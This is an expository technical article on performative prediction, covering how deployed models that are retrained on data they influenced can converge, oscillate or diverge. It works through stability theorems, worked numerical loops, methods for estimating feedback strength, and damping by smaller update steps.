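# Damping methods for deployed models that are retrained on data they have influenced

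## How a deployed model changes the data it is retrained on

Organisations usually retrain a deployed predictive model on new data, deploy the new version, and repeat the process. When the model influences what people click, buy or report, or which treatment they get, each new version is trained on data that the previous one helped to produce. This cycle is a retraining loop. Successive versions can settle until they hardly differ, swing back and forth, or drift without limit. Engineers have five main ways to damp the loop: take smaller update steps, penalise distance from a reference model, retrain less often, randomise over models or actions, or model how the data will respond before updating. They can also mix in old data, or data that no model has influenced.

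*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives the example of predicted watch time. A video platform predicts how long a visitor will watch each video and displays the videos with the highest predictions most prominently. Visitors watch prominent videos for longer, so a prediction that starts out too high becomes partly true, and the next model, trained on the recorded watch times, inherits some of the excess. Watch time still depends partly on how good the video is, whatever the model predicted.

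This kind of feedback, where a prediction makes itself more accurate, is self-reinforcing. Feedback can also be self-negating, where a prediction makes itself less accurate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that predicts a small country road will be fastest for drivers leaving a concert. So many of them take the road that it jams.

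A model's predictions can change its later training data in several ways. They can change the outcome being predicted. In a lending example from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), a bank charges higher interest rates to applicants with a high predicted risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. Predictions can also change the model's input features, since applicants may adjust their finances to suit the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) adds sampling as another way. Decisions alter who appears in the data, so some groups shrink from round to round and in extreme cases disappear from the training set.

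Economists encountered this problem long before machine learning researchers did. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it described and so make itself wrong. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, some forecast comes true even after publication, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in their survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. If the outcome is plotted against the forecast, with both between 0 and 1, an unbroken curve from the left edge of the square to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome it causes. The argument does not establish whether a forecaster who keeps revising would reach that point.

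### The basic definitions

A model has parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. A data point z usually consists of some features and an outcome. The distribution map D takes θ and returns D(θ), the distribution of z when the model with parameters θ is deployed. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ. D(θ) depends only on the model currently deployed, so deploying the same model in March and again in September produces the same distribution of data, whichever models were deployed in between.

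A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on one data point, for instance by the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The risk of a model on some distribution Q is its average loss there:

Risk(θ, Q) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from Q.

The performative risk of a model is its risk on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

This quantity is awkward to minimise because θ is both the model under evaluation and the cause of the data. A team that has deployed one model has seen D(θ) only for that model.

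Most teams do something simpler. Full retraining, which the literature calls repeated risk minimization, replaces the model each round with the one that best fits the latest data:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θₜ)),

where "argmin" means the value of θ that makes the risk smallest. A stable point is a model that this procedure returns unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data it produces:

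θ_PS = argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)).

The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk:

θ_PO = argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ)).

The last two formulas differ in the data used to compare candidates. The formula for the stable point evaluates every candidate on the same data, generated by θ_PS, while the formula for the optimum evaluates each candidate on the data it would itself generate.

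Perdomo and colleagues show the gap between the stable point and the performative optimum with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the outcome is 1 with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX, and the model predicts 1/2 + θX. The number μ is the real signal and ε is the strength of the feedback. Under squared loss, the stable point is μ/(1 − ε) and the performative optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, the stable model predicts a 77% chance of a 1 when X is +1, and 77% of such cases come out as 1. The optimal model predicts 90%, but only 80% come out as 1. Although it is overconfident, its performative risk is lower, 0.170 against 0.179, because its more extreme predictions push the outcomes closer to certainty, where they are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A low performative risk therefore doesn't show that a model's predicted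 probabilities are accurate either.

When feedback is weak, the stable point and the optimum are close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that they are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit, and ε and γ are the sensitivity and curvature defined below. The stable point has the practical advantage that a team can check for it by collecting data under the current model, retraining, and seeing whether the new model does any better on those data. No such check exists for the optimum, because a team cannot in general tell from data gathered under one model how another would perform once deployed.

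### When full retraining settles

The central theorem of the 2020 paper gives a condition under which full retraining must settle. Suppose the loss is γ-strongly convex and β-smooth, and the distribution map has sensitivity ε. If εβ/γ < 1, there is exactly one stable point, and full retraining approaches it from any starting model at a geometric rate:

‖θₜ − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖.

The double bars stand for ordinary distance between parameter vectors.

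The sensitivity ε limits how much the data distribution can shift when the model changes. If D(θ) is the data distribution under model θ, then W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for every pair of models θ and θ′. Here W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. When ε = 0, the model has no influence on the data.

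The constants β and γ describe properties of the loss. During training, the gradient of the loss at each data point determines the direction and strength of that point's effect on the parameters. β-smoothness means that moving a data point by one unit changes this gradient by at most β. Perdomo and colleagues also assume a similar bound for changes in the parameters, but the proof in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey does not use it. Strong convexity means that the loss has curvature of at least γ everywhere, so the size of its gradient is at least γ times the distance from the minimum.

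The proof follows two models through one round. Say they start a distance d apart.

1. The data they produce differ by at most εd.
2. Take the model that fits the second set of data best. On those data the pulls on it cancel out. On the first set they need not, but since the data differ by at most εd, the leftover pull is at most βεd.
3. In a bowl of curvature γ, a leftover pull of that size means that the bottom is at most βεd/γ away. The bottom is the best fit to the first set of data.

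The two retrained models are therefore at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the two they replaced. If that factor is below 1, retraining is a contraction, so each round brings any two models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that retraining leaves exactly one model unchanged. Each round multiplies any other model's distance from that one by at most εβ/γ.

The condition compares the strength of the feedback with the curvature of the loss. Low curvature is dangerous because a small change in the data then moves the minimum of the loss a long way.

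### Where the assumptions fail

Perdomo and colleagues also show that full retraining can fail if any one of the three assumptions does not hold. In their most worrying example, the loss is linear in θ, so it has no curvature, and θ is restricted to values between −1 and 1. The best fit can then jump between −1 and 1 forever, however weak the feedback.

Something similar happens in a pricing example from the ICLR Blogposts explainer *Performative Prediction made practical*. A retailer sets a price, and demand falls as the price rises. Full retraining treats last month's demand as fixed, which makes revenue linear in the price, so it always picks an end of the permitted range. Demand then reacts, and the process never converges. Neural networks also violate the theorem's assumption, since their losses are generally not convex in the parameters. The theorem guarantees convergence when its conditions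 hold, but it doesn't rule out convergence when they fail. In the same post, a small neural network for loan decisions, updated by one gradient step per round, reached a stable point in simulation.

Real institutions also break the assumption that data respond smoothly to changes in the model, usually by acting on a threshold. A school may offer help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Two nearly identical models can put the same student on opposite sides of that cutoff, which makes the data jump, so no finite ε bounds the change. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence of such a jump in graduation rates among public school students in Wisconsin. The mechanism is less clear. The state's early warning system, which ran from 2012 to 2023, sorted students into low, moderate and high risk,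 but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), schools got no rules for acting on the scores and nobody systematically recorded what they did.

A toy version shows the damage. Suppose help always works and students without it always fail. A model that predicts failure triggers help, and the student graduates. The retrained model predicts success, help stops, and the student fails. Full retraining produces 1, 0, 1, 0 without end, and no stable point exists for it to find. (Randomising over models gets round this.)

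The theorem also assumes that the data have fully responded to the deployed model before the next one is trained, and that this response does not depend on earlier models. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may adjust within hours, while loan applicants can take years to work out how to respond to a lender's model. The theorem further assumes that each model is fitted exactly to unlimited data. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues need the stricter condition εβ/γ < 1/2, and they prove only that the model ends up close to the stable point.

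The condition may fail even where the assumptions hold. In the original paper's simulation, a bank retrains a credit model on 18,357 applicants, each of whom shifts three features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. As expected, full retraining settled within a few rounds at small sensitivities and diverged at large ones, but only one of the sensitivities tried, 0.01, met the condition. Hardt regards strong influence as the normal state of deployed systems and criticises earlier theory for treating influence as a small error. There is little field evidence on how common strong influence is. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of models in the real world; nearly all experiments attach an invented response to a fixed dataset.

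### Three test loops

A loop with a single parameter is enough to show most of what can go wrong. Let the model be one number θ, and let the best fit to the data it produces be 1 + bθ. Full retraining then gives

θₜ₊₁ = 1 + bθₜ.

For the video platform, θ could be a video's predicted watch time in minutes above the average, so it can be negative. The 1 means that the video would be watched for one minute more than the average if the prediction had no influence. The feedback coefficient b is how far the best fit moves when the deployed model moves by one unit. It is positive for self-reinforcing feedback and negative for self-negating feedback. Teams can estimate b from their own loop, for instance from how far successive versions move. Perdomo and colleagues use the same loop, with positive feedback, to show that their condition cannot be relaxed.

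A fixed point satisfies θ = 1 + bθ, so it lies at 1/(1 − b). Subtracting it from both sides of the update shows that each round multiplies the difference between θ and the fixed point by b, the error multiplier. The loop converges when |b| < 1. Under squared loss, β = γ and ε = |b|, so the theorem's condition is also |b| < 1. The table shows five rounds of full retraining for each loop, starting from θ = 0.

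| | Overshooting loop, b = −3 | Slow loop, b = 0.9 | Runaway loop, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Round 2 | −2 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Round 3 | 7 | 2.71 | 4.75 |
| Round 4 | −20 | 3.44 | 8.13 |
| Round 5 | 61 | 4.10 | 13.19 |
| Fixed point | 0.25 | 10 | −2 |
| Distance from it at the start | 0.25 | 10 | 2 |
| Distance from it after round 5 | 60.75 | 5.90 | 15.19 |

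The overshooting loop starts with a small error. For example, θ could be the predicted delay on a road, relative to a normal day, where each extra minute of predicted delay deters enough drivers to cut the actual delay by three minutes. Each retrained model corrects the previous model's error in the right direction but by far too much, so the error changes sign and triples each round.

The slow loop does settle, as the theorem guarantees, but it takes 44 rounds to come within 0.1 of its fixed point. For a team that retrains monthly, that is more than three and a half years. The remaining distance is always nine times the last change between versions. Because those changes shrink steadily, from 1 in the first round to 0.66 in the fifth, someone watching only them might conclude that the loop had nearly finished. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) restates the general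 point that convergence slows as the contraction factor approaches 1.

In the runaway loop, each change is 1.5 times as large as the one before. There is a fixed point at −2, but full retraining moves θ away from it, upwards without limit from any start above −2 and downwards without limit from any start below. If b were exactly 1, there would be no fixed point, and θ would rise by 1 every round.

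The theorem depends only on the absolute value of b, so it does not distinguish b = −3, where the loop overshoots, from b = 3, where it runs away. The two cases need different remedies.

Real models have many parameters, so the single number b becomes a matrix B. Hardt proves that full retraining of such a linear loop converges from every starting point if and only if all eigenvalues of B are smaller than 1 in magnitude. An eigenvalue is the factor by which B scales a particular direction, so along that direction the loop behaves like a one-parameter loop with the eigenvalue as its b. The same model can therefore overshoot in some directions, converge slowly in others and diverge in still others. The analysis is not limited to squared loss, because Hardt derives the same update for models of click probability, provided the log-odds of a click respond linearly to the deployed model.

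### Two ways to fail

The overshooting and runaway loops are easy to notice when comparing model versions, because their parameters swing or grow. A loop can also settle on a mistake, and its parameters then stop changing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model is retrained on do not contradict it. A frozen error is a mistake that persists because the settled loop keeps producing data that agree with it.

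The slow loop ends at 10 for a video that would get a watch time of 1 without the model's help. The forecast is exactly right, since a prediction of 10 produces a watch time of 10, but it is ten times too high as a measure of how good the video is. Hardt points out that this inflation doesn't affect ranking when b is the same for every video, because all the predictions grow by the same factor. But b can differ between videos. If one video has a merit of 1 and a b of 0.9, and another has a merit of 2 and a b of 0.5, the first settles at 10 and the second at 4. The platform then shows the worse video above the better one, even though both predictions match the recorded watch times.

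In the runaway loop, a video that would earn a minute more than average on its own merits has a stable prediction of two minutes less than average. The platform shows the video less, visitors watch it less, and the prediction comes true. This problem does not show up in the performative risk. In the simple loop, under squared loss and with noise of constant size, the performative risk is (1 + bθ − θ)² plus a constant. It is smallest exactly at the stable point, so the model with θ = −2 has the lowest performative risk in this example.

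So anyone choosing a damping method has to check separately whether the loop settles and whether it settles on a correct prediction. Switching off retraining makes the loop settle immediately for any b. But if the slow loop is stopped at its starting value of 0, the model predicts 0 in every later round, while the observed outcome is 1.

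## Measuring how strongly the model moves its own data

The right way to damp a loop depends on the sign and size of its feedback coefficient b, so a team should estimate b before choosing a method. Suppose the team moves the model only a quarter of the way to each new best fit, starting from 0. In the overshooting loop, where b = −3, the first best fit is 1, so the model moves to 0.25, which is the fixed point. In the runaway loop, where b = 1.5, the first best fit is also 1, so the model again moves to 0.25, and the two loops look identical after one round. But the runaway loop's fixed point is −2, so the model has moved away from it, though more slowly than under full retraining.

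The easiest estimate of b to make uses only model versions the team already has. More reliable estimates require giving some users predictions that differ from the deployed model's.

### Comparing successive models

Hardt shows that three consecutive models are enough to find b if nothing except the model changes the data. Write the simple loop with a general constant a in place of 1:

θₜ₊₁ = a + bθₜ

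θₜ₊₂ = a + bθₜ₊₁.

Subtracting the first line from the second removes a:

θₜ₊₂ − θₜ₊₁ = b(θₜ₊₁ − θₜ).

So b is the latest change between models divided by the change before it. The first three models in the slow loop are 0, 1 and 1.9, so the changes are 1 and 0.9, and b = 0.9. The first line then gives a = 1, and the fixed point is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The team can calculate this after two rounds, whereas full retraining would take 44 rounds to get close to it. The method also works when the loop diverges. The runaway loop's first three models, 0, 1 and 2.5, correctly give b = 1.5 and a fixed point of −2.

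The ratio needs a correction if the team trained with a penalty on large predictions. With squared loss and a penalty of λθ², each update is (a + bθₜ)/(1 + λ). The ratio of successive changes is b/(1 + λ), so the team has to multiply it by 1 + λ to recover b. In the runaway loop with λ = 1, the successive models are 0, 0.5 and 0.875. The ratio of their changes is 0.75, which looks safe, but b is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. A team that forgot the correction might decide that the loop doesn't need the penalty, remove it, and cause the runaway.

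For larger models, Hardt compares predictions. The team can score one fixed set of cases with all three models and regress the second change in predictions on the first, with no intercept. If b differs between videos, the team can take the ratio for each video separately. Estimation is harder when the prediction for one video affects the watch time of another, because the team then needs the whole matrix B. Estimating B for a linear model with 100 parameters takes at least 102 versions of the model.

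The method fails when the outside world changes too. Suppose the slow loop's constant rises from 1 to 1.1 between the two rounds, perhaps because the subject of the video is in the news. The third model becomes 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.0 instead of 1.9, and the estimate of b becomes 1.0, so the team would wrongly conclude that its loop has no fixed point.

In general, the estimate equals b plus the drift divided by the earlier of the two changes, so the error grows as the loop settles and the changes shrink. After 44 undisturbed rounds, the slow loop moves by only about 0.01 per round, and a drift of 0.1 at that point would produce an estimate of about 11. Random error from finite training data distorts the ratio in the same way.

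Waiting for more rounds doesn't help. If the constant keeps rising by 0.1 per round, the models are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and every ratio is 1. A loop with b = 1 and no drift produces the same sequence, as does a loop with no feedback whose constant rises by 1 each round. Nobody can distinguish these three loops using only the version history. Hardt notes that under drift, isolating b from the ratio requires further assumptions about how the environment changes.

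An easy check is to keep the same model deployed for an extra round. If the best fit still changes, the cause is either outside drift or users who are still adjusting to the model.

### Detecting the model's influence in a data stream

*When Predictions Shape Reality* uses a hospital to illustrate the two sources of change. An ageing population changes the mix of patients regardless of the hospital's predictions, while a triage model may alter which patients arrive. Ordinary drift detectors raise an alarm in both cases and don't distinguish between them.

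*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test to distinguish the influence of a model's predictions from other causes of change in the data. For some incoming cases, the test replaces the model's predictions with a checkerboard pattern, dividing the range of one feature into bands and predicting 1 and 0 in alternate bands. It swaps the two labels every time a fixed number of cases has passed. If predictions influence which cases turn up later, the number of cases in each band should rise and fall in step with the swaps. Changes from other causes, such as an ageing population, should not follow that schedule. A statistical test then compares how the density of each class changed where the checkerboard predicted it correctly and where it predicted it wrongly.

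This method was tested on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, in which certain predictions made similar cases slightly more common or slightly rarer. In the self-negating version, the test detected the feedback in at least 94% of runs at the two strongest settings, 50% at the next and 4% at the weakest. With no feedback, it raised a false alarm in 10% of runs, and the false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 20% across all the experiments. The paper calls this low, but the significance level was 1%. Outside drift did little harm unless sudden shocks came more often than the swaps.

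The test was also tried on three real datasets with artificial feedback added. It worked well on data about water quality and loans, except at the weakest setting, and failed on credit-card data in which only 0.172% of cases belonged to the rarer class.

DDM, one of two standard drift detectors run for comparison, looks for a rising error rate and missed the feedback every time. A team that monitors only its error rate may not notice self-reinforcing feedback.

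The checkerboard test detects whether the model moves its own data, but it does not estimate b. It requires deliberately wrong predictions, which would be hard to justify in a hospital. It also has to run early. Gower-Winter and colleagues found that detection becomes much harder once the deployed model has driven the stream to a stable state, because the data have stopped moving.

### Showing different predictions at the same time

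Randomised exposure gives the size of b as well as its sign. The platform randomly assigns visitors to slices, shows each slice a different prediction or ranking during the same period, and regresses the outcome on what it showed. In the slow loop, the platform could show one slice the video as prominently as it would for a prediction of 0, and another as prominently as it would for a prediction of 1. Average watch times would be 1 and 1.9, so b = 0.9. If drift in the outside world raises both averages by 0.1, they become 1.1 and 2.0, and the difference is still 0.9.

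Noise makes b hard to estimate. If watch times vary between visitors with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, two slices of 20,000 visitors each give a standard error of 0.1 for b. The 95% interval is then roughly 0.7 to 1.1, which is too wide to show whether the loop settles. Four times as many visitors would halve the standard error. Setting the two predictions two units apart would also halve it, but users notice large changes.

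*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) describes an experiment on Bing that was part of the European Commission's antitrust case against Google. The experiment ended after one week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality.

Their own study made smaller changes. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that changed Google results pages. For each query, the extension chose at random whether to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, hide ads and shopping boxes, or combine hiding with a swap. It made the changes in about 40 milliseconds, before the page became visible. Between September 2023 and January 2024 they collected 56,971 clicks. They kept 45,625 after dropping, among others, clicks from each person's first four days, when awareness of the study might have affected behaviour.

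On Google, the top result's click rate fell from 43% to 24% when the extension moved it down one place, and it lost more than half its clicks when moved down two. Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. Clicks like these would seem to confirm any of the orderings, so a ranking model retrained on them could keep repeating an earlier error. Quality still mattered, since Google's original top result drew more clicks in first place than the other results did there. The participants were a convenience sample, and only about 600 queries went to Bing, so the even larger effect there is uncertain.

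These figures are effects of position, so to find b, the effect of a prediction, a team also has to know how far a change in the prediction moves the result on the page. Suppose the predicted click rates of the top two results are one percentage point apart. Lowering the first prediction by slightly more than one point swaps the results and lowers the actual click rate of the former top result by 19 points, so b is about 19 for that change. A smaller change doesn't affect the order, so b is 0. It therefore makes sense to test changes about as large as those that retraining usually makes.

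### Responses at a cutoff

An organisation that uses a cutoff in a model's scores to label people can sometimes measure the label's effect without an experiment. People just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike apart from their label, so a jump in outcomes at the cutoff is probably an effect of the label. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) applied it to Wisconsin's dropout warning system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*.

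They estimated that a high-risk label, compared with a moderate-risk one, raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points (95% interval −2.0 to 11.6). A moderate-risk label, compared with a low-risk one, raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). These estimates suggest self-negating feedback, since a higher-risk label was followed by more graduation, but both intervals include zero. Farina and Perdomo present the jump in graduation as established, which these numbers don't support. The intervals are wide because few students are close to a cutoff, and the first estimate uses only 1,888 students from a dataset of about 215,000.

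Even if the jump is real, its size limits the damage. Suppose the label adds 5 points to a group's graduation rate. Full retraining can switch the label on and off only for groups whose rate without the label is less than 5 points below the cutoff. Their predictions swing by 5 points, whereas in the toy version of the school example, predictions swing all the way from 0 to 1.

Comparing successive models would have been little use in Wisconsin because the state had to wait for students to graduate before it could train on their data. It trained its 2020–21 model for eighth-graders on students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16.

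### When users affect one another

Comparing random slices of users gives the wrong answer when one user's outcome depends on what other users see. In the overshooting loop, for example, a predicted delay keeps drivers off a road. If a navigation app shows half of its drivers a predicted delay of 0 minutes and the other half a delay of 1 minute, some drivers in the second half avoid the road. But everyone still on the road sits in the same traffic, so both halves record the same delay. The comparison gives b = 0, although the true value is −3.

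Mendler-Dünner and colleagues must assume that rearranging the results of one query doesn't change behaviour on another. This is plausible for small changes to a person's search results, but much less so for roads, housing or job markets. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner need a similar assumption to treat the effect of position as a lower limit on a platform's power over its users.

The usual remedy is to randomise larger units that have little contact with one another, such as whole cities, or to switch one city back and forth on randomly chosen days. This captures the traffic jam but leaves far fewer units to compare. A trial in 40 cities yields roughly 40 independent observations, however many drivers take part. Even with larger units, a short trial still misses slow responses.

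### Loops with both kinds of drift

Even a team that knows b exactly may have a loop that never settles, because the outside world keeps moving. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, analyse this case. In their model, the data at round t come from a mixture:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ.

αₜ is the share of the data drawn from Pₜ, a distribution that may change from round to round but that the deployed model cannot influence. Full retraining then multiplies the distance to the current stable point by at most (1 − αₜ)εβ/γ per round, compared with εβ/γ in the original theorem. In the runaway loop, an outside share above one third lowers the effective coefficient from 1.5 to below 1. A randomised comparison across the whole population measures b with the outside data's effect included, and this value determines whether the loop contracts.

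If Pₜ keeps changing, so does the stable point, and retraining has to chase it. Lee and Zrnic limit the total cost of the chase. They add up, over all rounds, how much higher the model's performative risk is than that of the current stable point. The sum is at most

L/(1 − m) × (starting distance + total movement of the stable point),

where m is the largest contraction factor in any round and L limits how fast the performative risk changes with the parameters.

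The slow loop shows how much the factor 1/(1 − m) matters. When the loop's constant rises by 0.1 per round, the stable point moves from 10 to 11 to 12 while the successive models are 0, 1 and 2, so the model always stays 10 behind. With b = 0.5 and the same drift, the lag would settle at 0.4.

In simulations based on credit data for 30,000 people, Lee and Zrnic found that outside data could help or hurt. When the outside population changed at random every round, retraining did better if the share of outside data shrank quickly, but a large share was best when that population stayed fixed.

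### Choosing a method when b is uncertain

The two slices of 20,000 visitors gave an interval for b from 0.7 to 1.1. The fixed point 1/(1 − b) is 3.3 at the lower end, 10 at b = 0.9 and −10 at the upper end. Hardt points out that a team can stop after two rounds and move directly to the calculated stable point, but with an interval this wide, the calculated point could be far from the true one. Other methods that compute the update from an estimated response are subject to the same error.

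A penalty requires much less information. With the penalty λθ², the loop settles whenever the absolute value of b is below 1 + λ, so λ = 1 works for any b between −2 and 2. The slow loop then settles at 1/(2 − b), which is 0.77 for b = 0.7 and 1.11 for b = 1.1, so the team can predict the result well without knowing b precisely. However, if b is 0.9, the result is far from 10, the only prediction that would come true.

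Smaller steps are enough if the whole interval for b lies below 1, provided that the team chooses the step size for the lowest value in it. If the interval includes 1, smaller steps may fail, because they cannot stop a runaway. Near a cutoff, b has no single value, and randomising over models may work better than smaller steps.

An average can also be misleading. If half of a platform's videos have b = 1.5 and the other half have b = −1.1, the average is only 0.2, but full retraining doesn't settle for any of them. The team should choose its damping based on the most extreme groups it can measure.

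## Taking smaller or shrinking update steps

A team can damp a loop by moving the deployed model only part of the way to each new best fit. In the simple loop, a small enough step eliminates overshooting of any size. Smaller steps make a slow loop slower, and they cannot stop a runaway loop. They also don't change where the loop settles, so any frozen error remains.

### Repeated gradient descent

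In repeated gradient descent, each round consists of one gradient step instead of a full retraining:

1. Deploy the model θₜ and collect data from D(θₜ).
2. Compute the average gradient of the loss on those data at θₜ.
3. Subtract η times that gradient from θₜ to get θₜ₊₁.

Here η is the step size. The gradient measures how the loss would change if θ changed and the data stayed the same, so this method, like full retraining, does not account for the model's effect on the data.

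In the simple loop, with half the squared error as the loss, the average gradient is θₜ − (1 + bθₜ). The update is therefore

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η(1 + bθₜ − θₜ).

The model moves a fraction η of the way to the best fit, and η = 1 is full retraining. (A penalty on distance from the last model has the same effect.) Subtracting the fixed point 1/(1 − b) from both sides gives the error multiplier:

1 − η(1 − b).

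The loop settles when this multiplier is between −1 and 1, which requires b < 1 and a step between 0 and 2/(1 − b). The table lists the multiplier for each test loop.

| Step size η | Overshooting loop, b = −3 | Slow loop, b = 0.9 | Runaway loop, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full retraining) | −3 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.975 | 1.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.99 | 1.05 |

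The overshooting loop converges for every positive step size below 0.5. At 0.5, a model that starts at 0 alternates between 0.5 and 0 forever. At 0.25, the model reaches the fixed point in the first round.

A small step is a mistake for the slow loop. With η = 0.1, the error takes about 229 rounds to fall tenfold, against 22 under full retraining. If the team retrains monthly, that is 19 years instead of less than two. This loop would benefit from a step larger than 1. It converges with any step below 20, and η = 10 reaches the fixed point in one round by moving ten times the distance to the best fit. But such a long step is safe only if the team knows b precisely. If b could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.1, as in the earlier estimate from 40,000 visitors, the multiplier for η = 10 could be anywhere from −2 to 2.

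No positive step size stabilizes the runaway loop. A step size of 0.1 reduces the error's growth from 50% to 5% per round, so the error takes about 14 rounds to double. The slower growth gives the team more time to intervene, but it is also easier to mistake for an ordinary trend.

In a model with many parameters, a single step size has to suit every direction. If one direction has b = −3 and another has b = 0.9, the best common step is about 0.49, and the error takes about 46 rounds to fall tenfold. With separate steps of 0.25 and 1, it takes 22 rounds.

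### The threshold for gradient steps

Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) prove in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that repeated gradient descent with a suitable step size converges at a geometric rate whenever ε < γ/β, the same threshold as for full retraining. Perdomo and colleagues had previously needed a stricter condition for gradient steps. With β = γ, it required ε < 1/2 even for tiny steps, and they had asked whether gradient steps were less stable than full retraining.

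Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use an argument by Dmitriy Drusvyatskiy and Lin Xiao to explain why gradient steps work below the threshold. Ideally, the team would compute the gradient on the data that the stable point produces, but it only has data from the current model. The two gradients differ by at most εβ times the distance to the stable point, while the size of the ideal gradient is at least γ times that distance. If εβ < γ, the difference is too small to reverse the direction of the step, and it shrinks as the model approaches the stable point.

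At or above the threshold, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that gradient descent can fail for every sequence of positive step sizes. In their counterexample, every data point equals 1 + εθ, and the loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −βzθ + (γ/2)θ².

The best fit is (β/γ)(1 + εθ), so the feedback coefficient b is εβ/γ. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − η(γ − εβ). If ε > γ/β, then γ − εβ is negative and the multiplier is above 1 for every positive η. With β = γ = 1 and ε = 1.5, this is the runaway loop. If γ = 0, the loss has no curvature and the error grows however weak the feedback is.

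The counterexample has self-reinforcing feedback, so it doesn't show that small steps fail when feedback is self-negating. In the overshooting loop, ε is 3, three times the threshold, but the loop converges with any positive step below 0.5. A team that treated the threshold as a limit for all loops would give up on this one, even though a smaller step would easily fix it.

The theory doesn't distinguish the two kinds of feedback, and this also affects its step sizes. The constant step in the convergence proof is (γ − εβ)/(2(1 + ε²)β²). For the slow loop this is about 0.028, and the error then takes about 830 rounds to fall tenfold. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) derives a similar upper limit on the step for a method that trains on the worst data close to those observed. Both step sizes shrink to zero as ε approaches its threshold. Such small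 steps are sensible when the sign of the feedback is unknown, but in a self-reinforcing loop the ideal step, 1/(1 − b), grows as b approaches 1.

The guarantees are weaker for neural networks, whose losses are generally not convex. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that theorems that don't assume convexity guarantee only a model whose loss gradient is small on the data it produces. Such a model may not be the best fit to those data.

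### Updating after every data point

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also analyse greedy deploy, in which the team updates the model on a single data point and redeploys it immediately. A navigation app, for example, would update its travel-time model after every trip. In the simple loop, if z is one visitor's watch time, the update is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + ηₖ(z − θₖ).

A single watch time is a very noisy estimate of the best fit. If the step size stays constant, each new data point keeps pushing the model around, and the error never disappears. Let σ be the standard deviation of watch times around their average. The variance of the model around the fixed point eventually levels off at

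ησ² / [(1 − b)(2 − η(1 − b))].

With σ = 10 minutes and η = 0.01, the slow loop eventually fluctuates around 10 with a standard deviation of 2.2 minutes, compared with 0.7 without feedback. Self-reinforcing feedback amplifies the noise because a prediction that is too high by chance raises the watch times that follow. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Stochastic Approximation Using Smooth Convex Envelopes* (Chen, Maguluri and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that, for any noisy update that contracts on average, a small constant step leaves a mean squared error roughly proportional to the step size.

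Shrinking the step size toward zero removes this noise floor. Below the threshold γ/β, greedy deploy with a suitable step-size schedule has an expected squared error of order 1/k after k updates, the same rate as stochastic gradient descent on fixed data. The typical distance from the stable point therefore falls like 1/√k, so making it ten times smaller takes 100 times as many updates.

### How shrinking steps can freeze a model

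If the steps shrink too fast, the model stops before it reaches the fixed point. Without noise, the share of the initial error that remains is the product of all the multipliers. For small steps this is roughly e^(−(1 − b)S), where S is the sum of the steps so far. If S approaches a finite limit, part of the initial error remains.

Suppose a team starts the slow loop at 0 with a step of one half, and halves the step every round. The steps add up to 1, and the model stops at about 0.97. The best fit to its data is then 1.87, but the steps have become too small to close the gap.

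Steps of 1/k have an infinite sum. Without feedback they work very well, because they make the model equal to the average of all the data so far. With feedback, update k multiplies the error by 1 − (1 − b)/k, so the error eventually falls like k^−(1 − b). In the slow loop this is k^−0.1, so k has to grow by a factor of 10¹⁰ to cut the error tenfold. Starting from the first update, the first such cut takes about five billion updates, or more than 160 years at one update per second.

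A team would probably not notice this, because the model looks settled. After 1,000 updates without noise, it has reached 5.3 and moves by only 0.0005 per update, although the best fit to its data is 0.47 higher and the fixed point is 4.7 higher.

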